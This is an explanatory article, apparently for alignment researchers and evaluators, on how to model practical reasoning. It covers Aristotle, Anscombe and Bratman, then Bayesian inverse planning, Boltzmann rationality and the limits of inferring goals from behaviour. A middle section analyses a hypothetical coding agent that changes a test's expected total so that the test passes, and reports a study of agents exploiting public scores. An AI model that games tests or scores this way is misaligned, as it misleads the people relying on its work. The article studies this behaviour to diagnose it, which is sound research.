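# How evaluators and alignment researchers model the practical reasoning of humans and AI agents

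## Practical reasoning and the parts of a model of it

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, such as planning a route to the airport or deciding whether to leave a job. Philosophers have written about it since Aristotle, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists build models of how people's beliefs and desires lead them to act. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, use these models to work out what people want. Evaluators, who test AI systems, use them to explain why a system did something and to predict what it will do next.

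Theoretical reasoning, by contrast, settles what to believe. Whether the last train will leave on time is a theoretical question, answered using evidence about trains. Whether to take that train is a practical question, answered by weighing the reasons for and against going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives two ways of drawing the line. In the first, theoretical reasoning explains and predicts, while practical reasoning evaluates. In the second, which the entry calls arguably better, both evaluate. A thinker weighs reasons for believing or doing something, and stops when she has settled the question she began with.

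Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. Joseph Raz holds that it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, John Broome that it can end in an intention, and Jonathan Dancy that it can end in the action itself. The question matters to modellers because people sometimes fail to do what they have concluded they should, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. The entry's example is someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. An observer who assumed that people always act on their conclusions would wrongly infer that this reader had judged the novel more important.

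### From Aristotle's syllogism to Anscombe's question

Aristotle, in *On the Motion of Animals*, compared acting to drawing a conclusion. The two premises of an ordinary syllogism lead to a belief, while those of a practical one, which concern something good and something possible, lead to an action. For example, an animal has an appetite for drink, perceives that something is drink, and drinks at once. In a longer example, a man needs a covering and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He then works back from the coat to the first thing he must get in order to make one.

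Later writers named this the practical syllogism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) argues that Aristotle meant the comparison to show what sets an animal moving rather than how a person deliberates, but that reading is contested. On either reading, the scheme includes a desire and a belief, and modern models keep both.

The scheme fails as deductive logic. Thomason's *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (2016) discusses an example that the philosopher Anthony Kenny adapted from Aristotle. A doctor wants to heal a patient. Balanced humours would heal him, heat would balance the humours, and rubbing would heat him, so the doctor decides to rub him. In symbols, the doctor infers S from P, Q → P, R → Q and S → R, which is invalid because something other than rubbing might also heal the patient. The premises show that rubbing is a means worth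 considering, but whether to choose it depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started instead with the finished action. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, "the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). The question doesn't apply if the person replies that she did not know she was doing the thing, or if the movement was involuntary, like a muscular jerk while falling asleep. It does apply if she replies "for no particular reason".

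Anscombe's best-known case is a man who moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Each time he is asked "Why?", his answer gives a wider description of the same action, from moving his arm to pumping to poisoning. Thompson (1998) notes in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, that the agent reasons in the reverse order, from the end to the means. In Anscombe's second version of the case, the man knows that the water is poisonous but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His arm moves as before, but his answer is not of the kind that would make the poisoning intentional. Anscombe therefore asked whether a man can settle what he intends just by what he says. The same question applies to any agent whose own account is part of the evidence of what it intends.

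She also illustrated how intention differs from belief. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket does not match their lists, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should correct the basket. A belief works like the detective's list and an intention like the shopper's.

### Intention as a commitment

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, does not use the concept of intention. In its standard account, an agent takes the action with the highest subjective expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, objected that this calculation takes time and that the world may change while the agent is calculating. They proposed that agents use plans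 to reduce the amount of reasoning they have to do.

In Michael Bratman's theory, intentions differ from desires in that they resist reconsideration. A woman who has decided to attend a meeting at a fixed hour works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and takes her attendance for granted when she plans the rest of the day. A desire to attend, even if it were her strongest, would not have these effects, because she would have to weigh it again against every competing desire that came up.

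The 1988 paper turned the idea into a design for an artificial agent with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, which programmers call a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. One component proposes ways to complete the agent's unfinished plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A filter then removes options that clash with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. Because plans rest on incomplete knowledge, an override lets a clashing option through under certain conditions. For example, someone working in her garden should drop her plans if smoke comes out of the house. These conditions are hard to set because they must let the agent abandon plans that no longer make sense without making it reconsider at every surprise, which would remove the benefit of planning.

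Bratman and colleagues also noted that the filter will sometimes block an option that the agent would have chosen had she thought about it. An observer who assumes that she weighs every option will infer from her passing it over that she did not want it, when in fact she never considered it.

Whether intentions are a separate kind of state remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports that some philosophers still reduce intention to desire plus a belief about means. It also describes a problem for Bratman's theory. If the reason to stick to plans is that doing so benefits the agent in the long run, the theory seems to recommend behaving irrationally when sticking to a plan does not benefit the agent. A modeller does not have to settle this dispute, because she is interested in whether an agent does stick to its plans. If it does, a model that leaves this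 out will mispredict its behaviour.

### Three things people mean by a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses Shakespeare's Othello to show that the question "What was the reason?" is ambiguous. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him, falsely, that she is unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, so there is no normative reason for it. Othello's motivating reason, the consideration he acts on, is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is his belief that she is unfaithful, which is a fact about him rather than her. His jealousy also explains the killing, although he would hardly cite it as a reason in favour of killing her.

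One fact often plays more than one of these roles. A government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, and that may also justify the tax. But if ministers hold shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, they may adopt the same tax for profit, so their motive can differ from the justification. Models of behaviour are meant mainly to explain actions. They derive from Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that a reason consists of a favourable attitude and a belief which together cause the action, and they don't by themselves show whether the action was right.

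### Beliefs, preferences and a decision rule

A behavioural model is an analyst's account of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and decision rule produce its actions. The beliefs describe what the agent thinks the world is like, often as probabilities. The preferences describe how much it values each outcome, and a reward function expresses them as numbers. The decision rule, which is easy to overlook, turns beliefs and preferences into a choice.

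Thomason's examples of practical reasoning include a kitchen problem from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows the parts of a model separately. Five good eggs are in a bowl and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-egg omelette is worth 6 to the cook, a five-egg omelette 5 and a ruined one nothing, that having to wash the saucer takes away 0.5, and that the cook thinks there is a 5% chance the egg is rotten. A cook who maximises expected value breaks the egg into the bowl. A change to any one part of the model could lead the cook to use the saucer instead.

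| Model | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: expected value | 5.7 | 5.45 | 5 | Bowl |
| Different belief: 20% chance of rotten | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5 | Saucer |
| Different preference: washing costs 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.85 | 5 | Saucer |
| Different rule: smallest possible regret | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Saucer |

In the last row, the cook ignores probabilities. For each act, she works out the most it could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then picks the act for which that shortfall is smallest. All three cooks use the saucer, so someone who sees only that choice cannot tell which cook they are watching.

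The first kind of evidence about an agent is its behaviour. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour alone constantly face the saucer problem, though watching the cook on many mornings, with fresher and older eggs, would help. The second kind is what the agent reports. The cook can say that she distrusts the egg, but people sometimes sincerely misjudge their own motives. The third kind is the agent's internal states, which researchers study in people by measuring the brain. In AI systems, researchers can record every number the system computes, but they need to do further work to establish that a given pattern of numbers is, for example, a belief about eggs.

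### What an AI agent is

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, repeating this loop until it reaches a goal or exhausts a budget. In current AI agents, a large language model does the reasoning. The model only produces text. Surrounding software, called a harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a program or opening a file, and feeds the results back to the model as text. *Agentic Software* (2026) describes the loop as two steps, in which the model chooses an action from the current state and its memory, and executing that action yields the next state. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the loop as the defining feature because it lets the system try another strategy when one fails.

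An evaluator who attributes beliefs or preferences to an agent is describing a model in a particular setting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that a coding agent's performance can change with its interface even when the underlying model stays the same. It also distinguishes the ability to reason well from the authority to act.

Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This teaches it language and a great deal about the world, including how people explain what they do. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* credits much of the skill of today's agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable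 rewards, which a program can check automatically. For a coding task, the program may check whether the code passes its tests.

Such a model usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. In the ReAct design, which *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls the foundation of modern agents, the model writes a thought to plan its next action, acts, and reads the result before writing the next thought. An evaluator can therefore read text that resembles practical reasoning written down as it happens.

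### One edit and its possible explanations

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The test, a small program that checks another program, requires the total for a shopping basket to be 10.50, but a rounding error in the shop's code makes it return 10.49. The agent changes the 10.50 in the test to 10.49 instead of fixing the error, and the test passes.

The agent may have falsely believed that the test was out of date, perhaps because a comment elsewhere described an older pricing rule. If the test had been out of date, the edit would have been good work. Agents change test files as part of their normal work. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of the commits (saved sets of changes) made by coding agents added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. A false belief can be corrected with information, so an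 agent that made this mistake would repair the code if it were given the current pricing rules.

The agent may instead have had a different goal from the programmer's. Training rewarded passing tests, so the agent may have come to value passing them, whatever the code does. Such an agent can know that the test is right, so giving it the pricing rules wouldn't change its behavior. Its developers have to change what training rewards, for instance by scoring the code on additional tests that the agent can't see or edit.

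A faulty decision rule would produce the same edit even in an agent that believed the test was right and preferred working code. This agent takes the first action it finds that makes the test pass, without comparing it with the alternatives. More information would not help it much, and a new reward might target a preference that was already sound. It needs a better procedure, such as a step that makes it list the possible fixes and their consequences before it edits a file.

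Locking the test file would prevent the edit in all three cases without fixing the underlying problem in any of them. The agent that only wants the test to pass could still write code that returns 10.50 for this one basket. A general ban on editing tests would also stop agents from correcting tests that are out of date.

Related behaviour is common enough to make the diagnosis worthwhile. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) tested 13 coding agents on 34 tasks with both a public and a private score. The agents exploited the public score in 403 of 1,326 runs. Agents that did better on the private score exploited the public one more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72, so incompetence alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The correlation does not distinguish between the other explanations, because a stronger agent might be better at pursuing a score for its own sake, or quicker to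 conclude that the score is what the user wants.

In the shopping-basket case, the agent might remark in its chain of thought that the expected total looks outdated. This would support the false-belief explanation, provided the remark is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the edit. An evaluator can check this by running the task again and showing the agent the current pricing rules. If the agent still changes the test, a belief that the total was outdated was probably not its reason.

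## Inferring goals from what an agent does

An evaluator cannot always ask an agent what it wants, or trust the answer. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function by searching for one that would explain its behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward under a given reward function.

Much of this research aims at machines that serve people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that knowing a person's reward function is often more useful than copying what the person does. A machine needs the reward function if it has to outperform the person or act in surroundings where nobody has observed that person.

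In a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem, the observer knows which situations the agent can be in, what it can do in each, and what its actions lead to. The observer also has a record of what the agent did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formalised the problem in 2000, did not discuss how people arrive at their actions. As Cundy and Filan (2018) point out in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this amounts to assuming that people always take the best action. Under that assumption, the chosen option must be worth at least as much as every alternative, so each choice yields a set of inequalities. But a reward function that values every outcome at zero satisfies all of them. An observer who makes this assumption will also interpret a person's mistake as something she wanted.

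Bayesian inverse planning replaces the inequalities with probabilities. The observer lists some candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before the agent has done anything. The observer then assumes a decision rule and works out how probable the agent's action would be under each goal. Finally, Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior by that probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

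P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The result is called the posterior, and it serves as the prior when the agent acts again.

### The Boltzmann rule

The most common decision rule in this work is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in physics. It makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value:

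P(a) ∝ exp(β·U(a))

Here U(a) is the value of option a to the agent, including whatever the option leads to later. Dividing each option's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the options gives the probability that the agent chooses it. β controls how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more reliably. A negative β describes an agent that tends to take the worst option.

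With β = 1, an option worth 1 unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one worth 3 units more is about 20 times as likely. The agent therefore makes small mistakes much more often than large ones. Because β and U appear only as a product, doubling every value and halving β would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. The observer has to set the scale another way, such as by treating a minute's walk as one unit.

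Suppose a woman walks past café A, one minute from her door, to café B, four minutes from her door. Each minute of walking subtracts 1 unit from the value of the trip. The observer thinks it equally likely that she values a visit to B 5 units more than a visit to A and that she values the two equally. Counting the three extra minutes of walking, going to B is worth 2 units more to her than going to A if she prefers B, and 3 units less if she values the cafés equally.

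| Observer's assumption | Chance of going to B if she prefers it | Chance if she values both equally | Posterior that she prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| She does not know of A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The woman takes the same walk in each row, but the observer's conclusion ranges from near certainty to none. With β = 0.1, she would often walk to B by accident, so the observer learns little from the walk. If she has never noticed café A, she would go to B whichever café she prefers, so the observer learns nothing about her preference. The same is true if she knows of A but an existing plan keeps her from considering it, which Bratman's theory of intention allows.

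More observations help only if the observer's assumptions are right. Ten such walks would raise the posterior at β = 0.1 from 0.56 to 0.93, provided that each walk is a fresh choice. If the woman doesn't know about A, the posterior should still be 0.5 after ten walks. An observer who wrongly assumes that she does know will grow more confident with each walk and can't discover the error from her walks alone.

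### Where the exponential comes from

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the Boltzmann rule by accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. One of its examples is an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. In this account, an agent starts with a probability p₀(a) of choosing each option a, and thinking changes these probabilities to p(a). Larger changes use more resources.

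They require the cost of reaching an outcome to depend only on its probability, to be higher for less probable outcomes, and to add up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. The agent then chooses p to maximise its expected value minus the cost of thinking:

Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β)·Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/p₀(a))

The second sum measures how far p has moved from p₀, and 1/β is the price of each unit of movement. At the maximum, the agent cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another. This means that U(a) − (1/β)·log(p(a)/p₀(a)) must be the same for every option, and rearranging gives

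p(a) ∝ p₀(a)·exp(β·U(a))

If the agent initially favours no option over another, p₀ is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the Boltzmann rule.

Suppose the woman who prefers café B has β = 1 and starts out equally likely to choose either café. Thinking until she has a 0.88 chance of choosing B takes 0.33 units of effort. Becoming certain would take another 0.37 units but add only 0.24 to the expected value of her choice, so she stops at 0.88. A high β therefore describes someone for whom thinking takes little effort.

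The derivation also shows that the usual form of the rule leaves out habit. If the woman starts with a 0.9 chance of going to B because she always has, the observer's posterior that she prefers B falls from 0.95 to 0.76 at β = 1, since habit could explain much of what looked like a preference.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the same formula by asking what an observer should assume about a person who settles for a good enough option. Suppose the observer knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of the many patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing more about the person. Neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way, because Ortega and Braun describe an ideal way to limit deliberation, and Jeon and colleagues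 describe a cautious way to model someone about whom little is known.

### A comparison with people's own judgements

People infer each other's goals all the time. If a woman walking down a street suddenly turns and runs back, an onlooker may think she is behaving erratically, has changed her mind, or has finished an errand. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether Bayesian inverse planning predicts such judgements.

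In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three goals, marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied in the position of goal C, the dot's path, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

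Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. Three used inverse planning with a Boltzmann rule and differed only in what could count as a goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Inverse planning, goal can change | 0.97 |
| Rule of thumb, most recent move only | 0.96 |
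| Inverse planning, possible subgoal on the way | 0.93 |
| Inverse planning, one fixed goal | 0.82 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model because both favoured the same goal in most of the animations. They gave different results when the dot went round the wall although there was a gap in it. A dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Once the dot was round the wall, its moves led equally towards A and B, yet participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The inverse-planning models reproduced this judgement, while the rule of thumb rated A and B about equal. If the dot then turned towards B, participants and the model with a changeable goal switched to B, but the model with a fixed goal still favoured A.

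In mazes with a solid wall, participants learned little about whether the dot was heading for A or B when it went around the wall, because it had no other way to reach either. As with the café that the woman hadn't noticed, what observers can infer from an action depends on the agent's alternatives.

The model with a changeable goal fitted best at β = 2, and the one with a fixed goal at β = 0.5. The fixed-goal model fitted best with a lower β, meaning a noisier agent, because it could explain a detour only as noise. A low estimate of β can therefore mean that the agent is erratic or that the observer's list of possible goals is too short.

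The experiment supports inverse planning as an account of how people attribute goals, at least in small mazes when they know the possible goals. It cannot show that the attributions are correct, because the researchers drew the paths and the dots had no goals. An observer who applies the model to a real walker may well agree with other onlookers, but they could all be wrong about the walker's goal.

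### Comparisons, corrections and commands as choices

People also show what they want by choosing between two plans, pushing a robot's arm away from a table, giving an order or pressing an off switch. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices of the same form, which they call reward-rational choice. The observer first lists what the person could have done. Since a push or a sentence has no reward of its own, the observer then works out what each option would have made the robot do, a step known as grounding. The Boltzmann rule applies to the resulting robot behaviour:

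P(c) ∝ exp(β·r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the robot behaviour it stands for, and r is the reward function. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the observer uses their average reward.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee to a desk and can cross a rug or go round it on the left or the right. The observer thinks the owner is equally likely to consider crossing the rug 3 units worse than going round it or to have no preference about the route. With β = 1, the observer can interpret a comparison, a correction and a command as follows.

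| What the owner does | What she could have done | Chance if she minds | Chance if she doesn't | Posterior that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the left path over the rug path | Pick either path | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Pushes the robot to the left | Push left, push right, leave it alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Say that, or "Go to the desk" | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

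The observer interprets the command by comparing the paths each option leaves open to the robot. "Avoid the rug" leaves two harmless paths, while "Go to the desk" leaves all three and so has a one-in-three chance of the 3-unit loss, an average loss of 1 unit. If the owner's choices are independent given her preferences, the observer can multiply their likelihoods, and the three actions together raise the posterior to 0.80.

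An order to avoid the rug is only weak evidence that the owner cares about it, because the observer's list of alternative commands leaves out many things that an owner who doesn't care might say. If the observer adds nine more commands that leave all three paths open, the posterior rises to 0.70. Similarly, if a push takes effort worth 1 unit, the posterior after the push rises from 0.59 to 0.69, because an owner who didn't care would seldom bother.

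Thinking about alternatives also prevents some literal-minded mistakes. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But its owner would have told it to stand still if she wanted that, so a robot that considers what else she could have said will infer that she wants it to move. When someone switches a robot off, they could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. If people could have taken a short cut across a carpet but left no footprints on it, that suggests they avoid walking on it.

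Jeon and colleagues simulated robots learning a reward function from comparisons and from demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do. Demonstrations were more informative when the robot knew little about the reward function, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later. The simulated people chose without error, so the finding may not carry over to real people. Jeon and colleagues also warn that an observer who has to guess which options a person was choosing from may guess wrongly and infer a worse reward function.

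### Why behaviour fits too many explanations

In all these examples, the observer chose the decision rule in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could instead learn both the decision rule and the reward function from behaviour. They imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer would add nothing. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns the person's reward function into behaviour, including her errors and biases. Their argument has the following steps.

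1. Behaviour is evidence only about the planner and the reward function together. Every pair that produces the behaviour fits it equally well.
2. Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair. It only has to be combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.
3. If a planner fits with reward function R, the reversed planner fits with −R. A person who perfectly pursues what she values acts just like one who values the opposite and perfectly defeats her own aims.
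4. The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Here the simplest pair is the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
5. Simplicity does not pick out the right pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, and some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
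6. The observer therefore needs further assumptions about what people value or how they plan, which the behaviour alone cannot supply.

In the café example, the woman goes to B under each of the following pairs, but a helpful assistant would do very different things depending on the pair.

| How she chooses | What she values | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | B over A by 5 units, and less walking | Find a quicker way to B |
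| Takes the worst option | A over B by 5 units, and more walking | Take her to A by a long route |
| Goes to B whatever she values | Nothing | Nothing |
| Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what she does | Leave everything as it is |

Step 5 needs the most justification. Any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour can reproduce it when the planner is run on the reward function, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd pairs in the last two rows consist of a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code, so they are close to as simple as a fitting pair can be.

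A sensible pair contains more, because it must specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair for these buyers would have to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that behaviour does not determine the answer. These are reasons to expect a sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and do not prove it.

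The argument about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but Armstrong and Mindermann show only that a pair and its reverse are of similar complexity. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits would make one pair about a thousand times as likely as the other. Which pair benefits depends on the programming language, though, so a lucky choice of language would take the place of an assumption about people.

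The Boltzmann rule is a simple example of the problem. Changing the sign of both β and the values U leaves every probability the same, because exp(β·U) equals exp((−β)·(−U)).

### What can separate the explanations, and at what cost

Observers can often learn more by watching an agent in varied surroundings. Someone who gradually moved café B farther away could find the distance at which the woman gives up and goes to A, which would show how much more she values B. Armstrong and Mindermann report an earlier result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that if an agent always chooses the best option, observing it in a wide enough range of environments determines its reward function, except for the function's scale and zero point. But few observers can rearrange a person's surroundings, and the result assumes a perfect planner. Without that assumption, varying the environment cannot rule out a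 reversed planner with reversed rewards, which would behave the same way in every environment.

Observers can also look for evidence other than actions, such as by asking the woman whether she knows about café A or why she went to B. But her answer is also behaviour, and taking it at face value assumes that she is sincere and understands her own motives. Commands and corrections have the same limitation. In the rug example, an owner with β = −1 who values the robot crossing the rug would produce the same probabilities in every row.

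The process inside an agent is another source of evidence about its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand against Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see which calculation it performs. The observer would still need to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and neither brains nor trained language models come with such labels.

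Observers therefore have to make some assumptions about the planner. Requiring β to be positive excludes the perverse planner, and hardly anyone would object to it. People seem to share many assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, which would be hard to explain if they relied only on observation and simplicity.

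An observer who assumes more about an agent can infer more from its behaviour, but a false assumption can make the observer confident in a wrong conclusion. One proposal is to assume that people's apparent errors are sensible ways of saving mental effort, as they are for Ortega and Braun's agent. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply. It would also require human goals to be roughly those of evolution, a premise they reject.

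The Boltzmann rule is a strong assumption because it treats mistakes as random, when many are systematic. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes the same needlessly long route four days running. An observer who uses the rule and already knows that the commuter only wants a short walk will treat each day's choice as an independent mistake and still predict the short route on the fifth day. An observer who uses the rule to infer what the commuter wants will take the repeated choice as evidence that the commuter likes the long route. Cundy and Filan describe a similar error with a traveller who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An observer who assumes that she considered the bicycle may conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis.

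## Systematic error and limited planning in models of people

People make many of their mistakes repeatedly. A smoker who wishes she could quit still smokes every day. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule will correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow, but will take her smoking for a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the smoker to warn that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what someone values.

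### Giving in to temptation

Evans and colleagues modelled people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. In hyperbolic discounting, a common account of such changes, a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures her impatience. With k = 1 per day, she chooses $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

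Standard models use exponential discounting, which shrinks value by the same factor for each day of delay. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), this is the only form of discounting that never leads people to reverse their preferences merely because time has passed. With any other form, a modeller also has to decide what the person expects her later self to do.

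Evans and colleagues illustrate two possibilities with Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. Suppose the café is worth 15 to each of them and a donut 6, with k = 1 per minute. One donut shop is two minutes away. The direct route to the café takes five minutes and passes another donut shop after three. A detour that avoids this second shop takes six minutes.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the second shop's door |
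|---|---|---|
| First donut shop | 2 | |
| Second donut shop | 1.5 | 6 |
| Café by the direct route | 2.5 | 5 |
| Café by the detour | 2.1 | |

Alice is "naive", meaning that she expects her later self to share her present preferences. She sets out for the café by the direct route but goes into the second donut shop when she reaches it. Beth is "sophisticated" and foresees that she would do the same on that route. She expects the direct route to end with a donut worth 1.5, so she takes the detour.

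Alice's walk would be a mistake whichever place she preferred. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the first shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Under the Boltzmann rule, this can be explained only as noise. But if an observer knows that Alice is naive, that k = 1 and that a donut is worth 6 to her, they can infer that the café is worth between 12 and 18. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the first shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the second shop.

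In one test, the researchers gave their model three episodes in which the same agent chose donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points.

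People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. A group of 120 people who had seen the agent choose the café in two earlier episodes rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's route and Beth's. Another 71 people, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often supposed that the agent had a false belief, such as not knowing that the first shop was open, or liked one place better. As in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, the standard of comparison was other people's judgement.

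### What a wrong model of errors costs

Researchers can't look up a real person's reward function to check an inference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known reward functions and known biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s to a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a)·(r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′))

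The planner considers each action a and the situations s′ it might lead to. For each situation, she adds the immediate reward r to the value of what follows, multiplied by a discount rate γ, and weights the sum by its probability P. She then takes the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann choice produces random errors. Distorting P produces optimism or an illusion of control over chance events, and distorting r produces an excessive fear of losses. Lowering γ, or planning only a few steps ahead, makes the planner short-sighted.

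The researchers first told the observer the simulated person's exact bias. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make behaviour more informative than perfect planning, if the bias had the right strength and the observer had enough data. The researchers illustrate how with a driving simulation, in which the observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. They scored the observer by log loss, the average of −log of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

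| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her reward function, so the observer could not infer her preferences from what she did. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake the car in front. The observer could therefore tell which of these drivers cared a great deal about speed.

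Random errors can help in a similar way. Someone who always takes the better of two options shows which one she prefers but not by how much. Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes are rarer when she would lose more by them, so their frequency shows how strongly she prefers the better option.

These advantages depend on the observer having the right model of the person. When the observer wrongly assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This mistake harmed the inferences far more than any difference in how informative the biases were. In one example, a short-sighted agent in a small grid can reach a nearby reward or a larger one farther away. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the larger reward and goes to the nearer one. The observer assumes that she compared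 the two and concludes that the nearer reward is worth almost as much.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. Knowing only that the person was short-sighted also helped, even if the observer mistook a limited planning horizon for a low discount rate. But irrational behavior is more useful to the observer than perfect planning only if the observer has a precise model of it, and Chan and colleagues did not test real people.

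### Fitting β to the person

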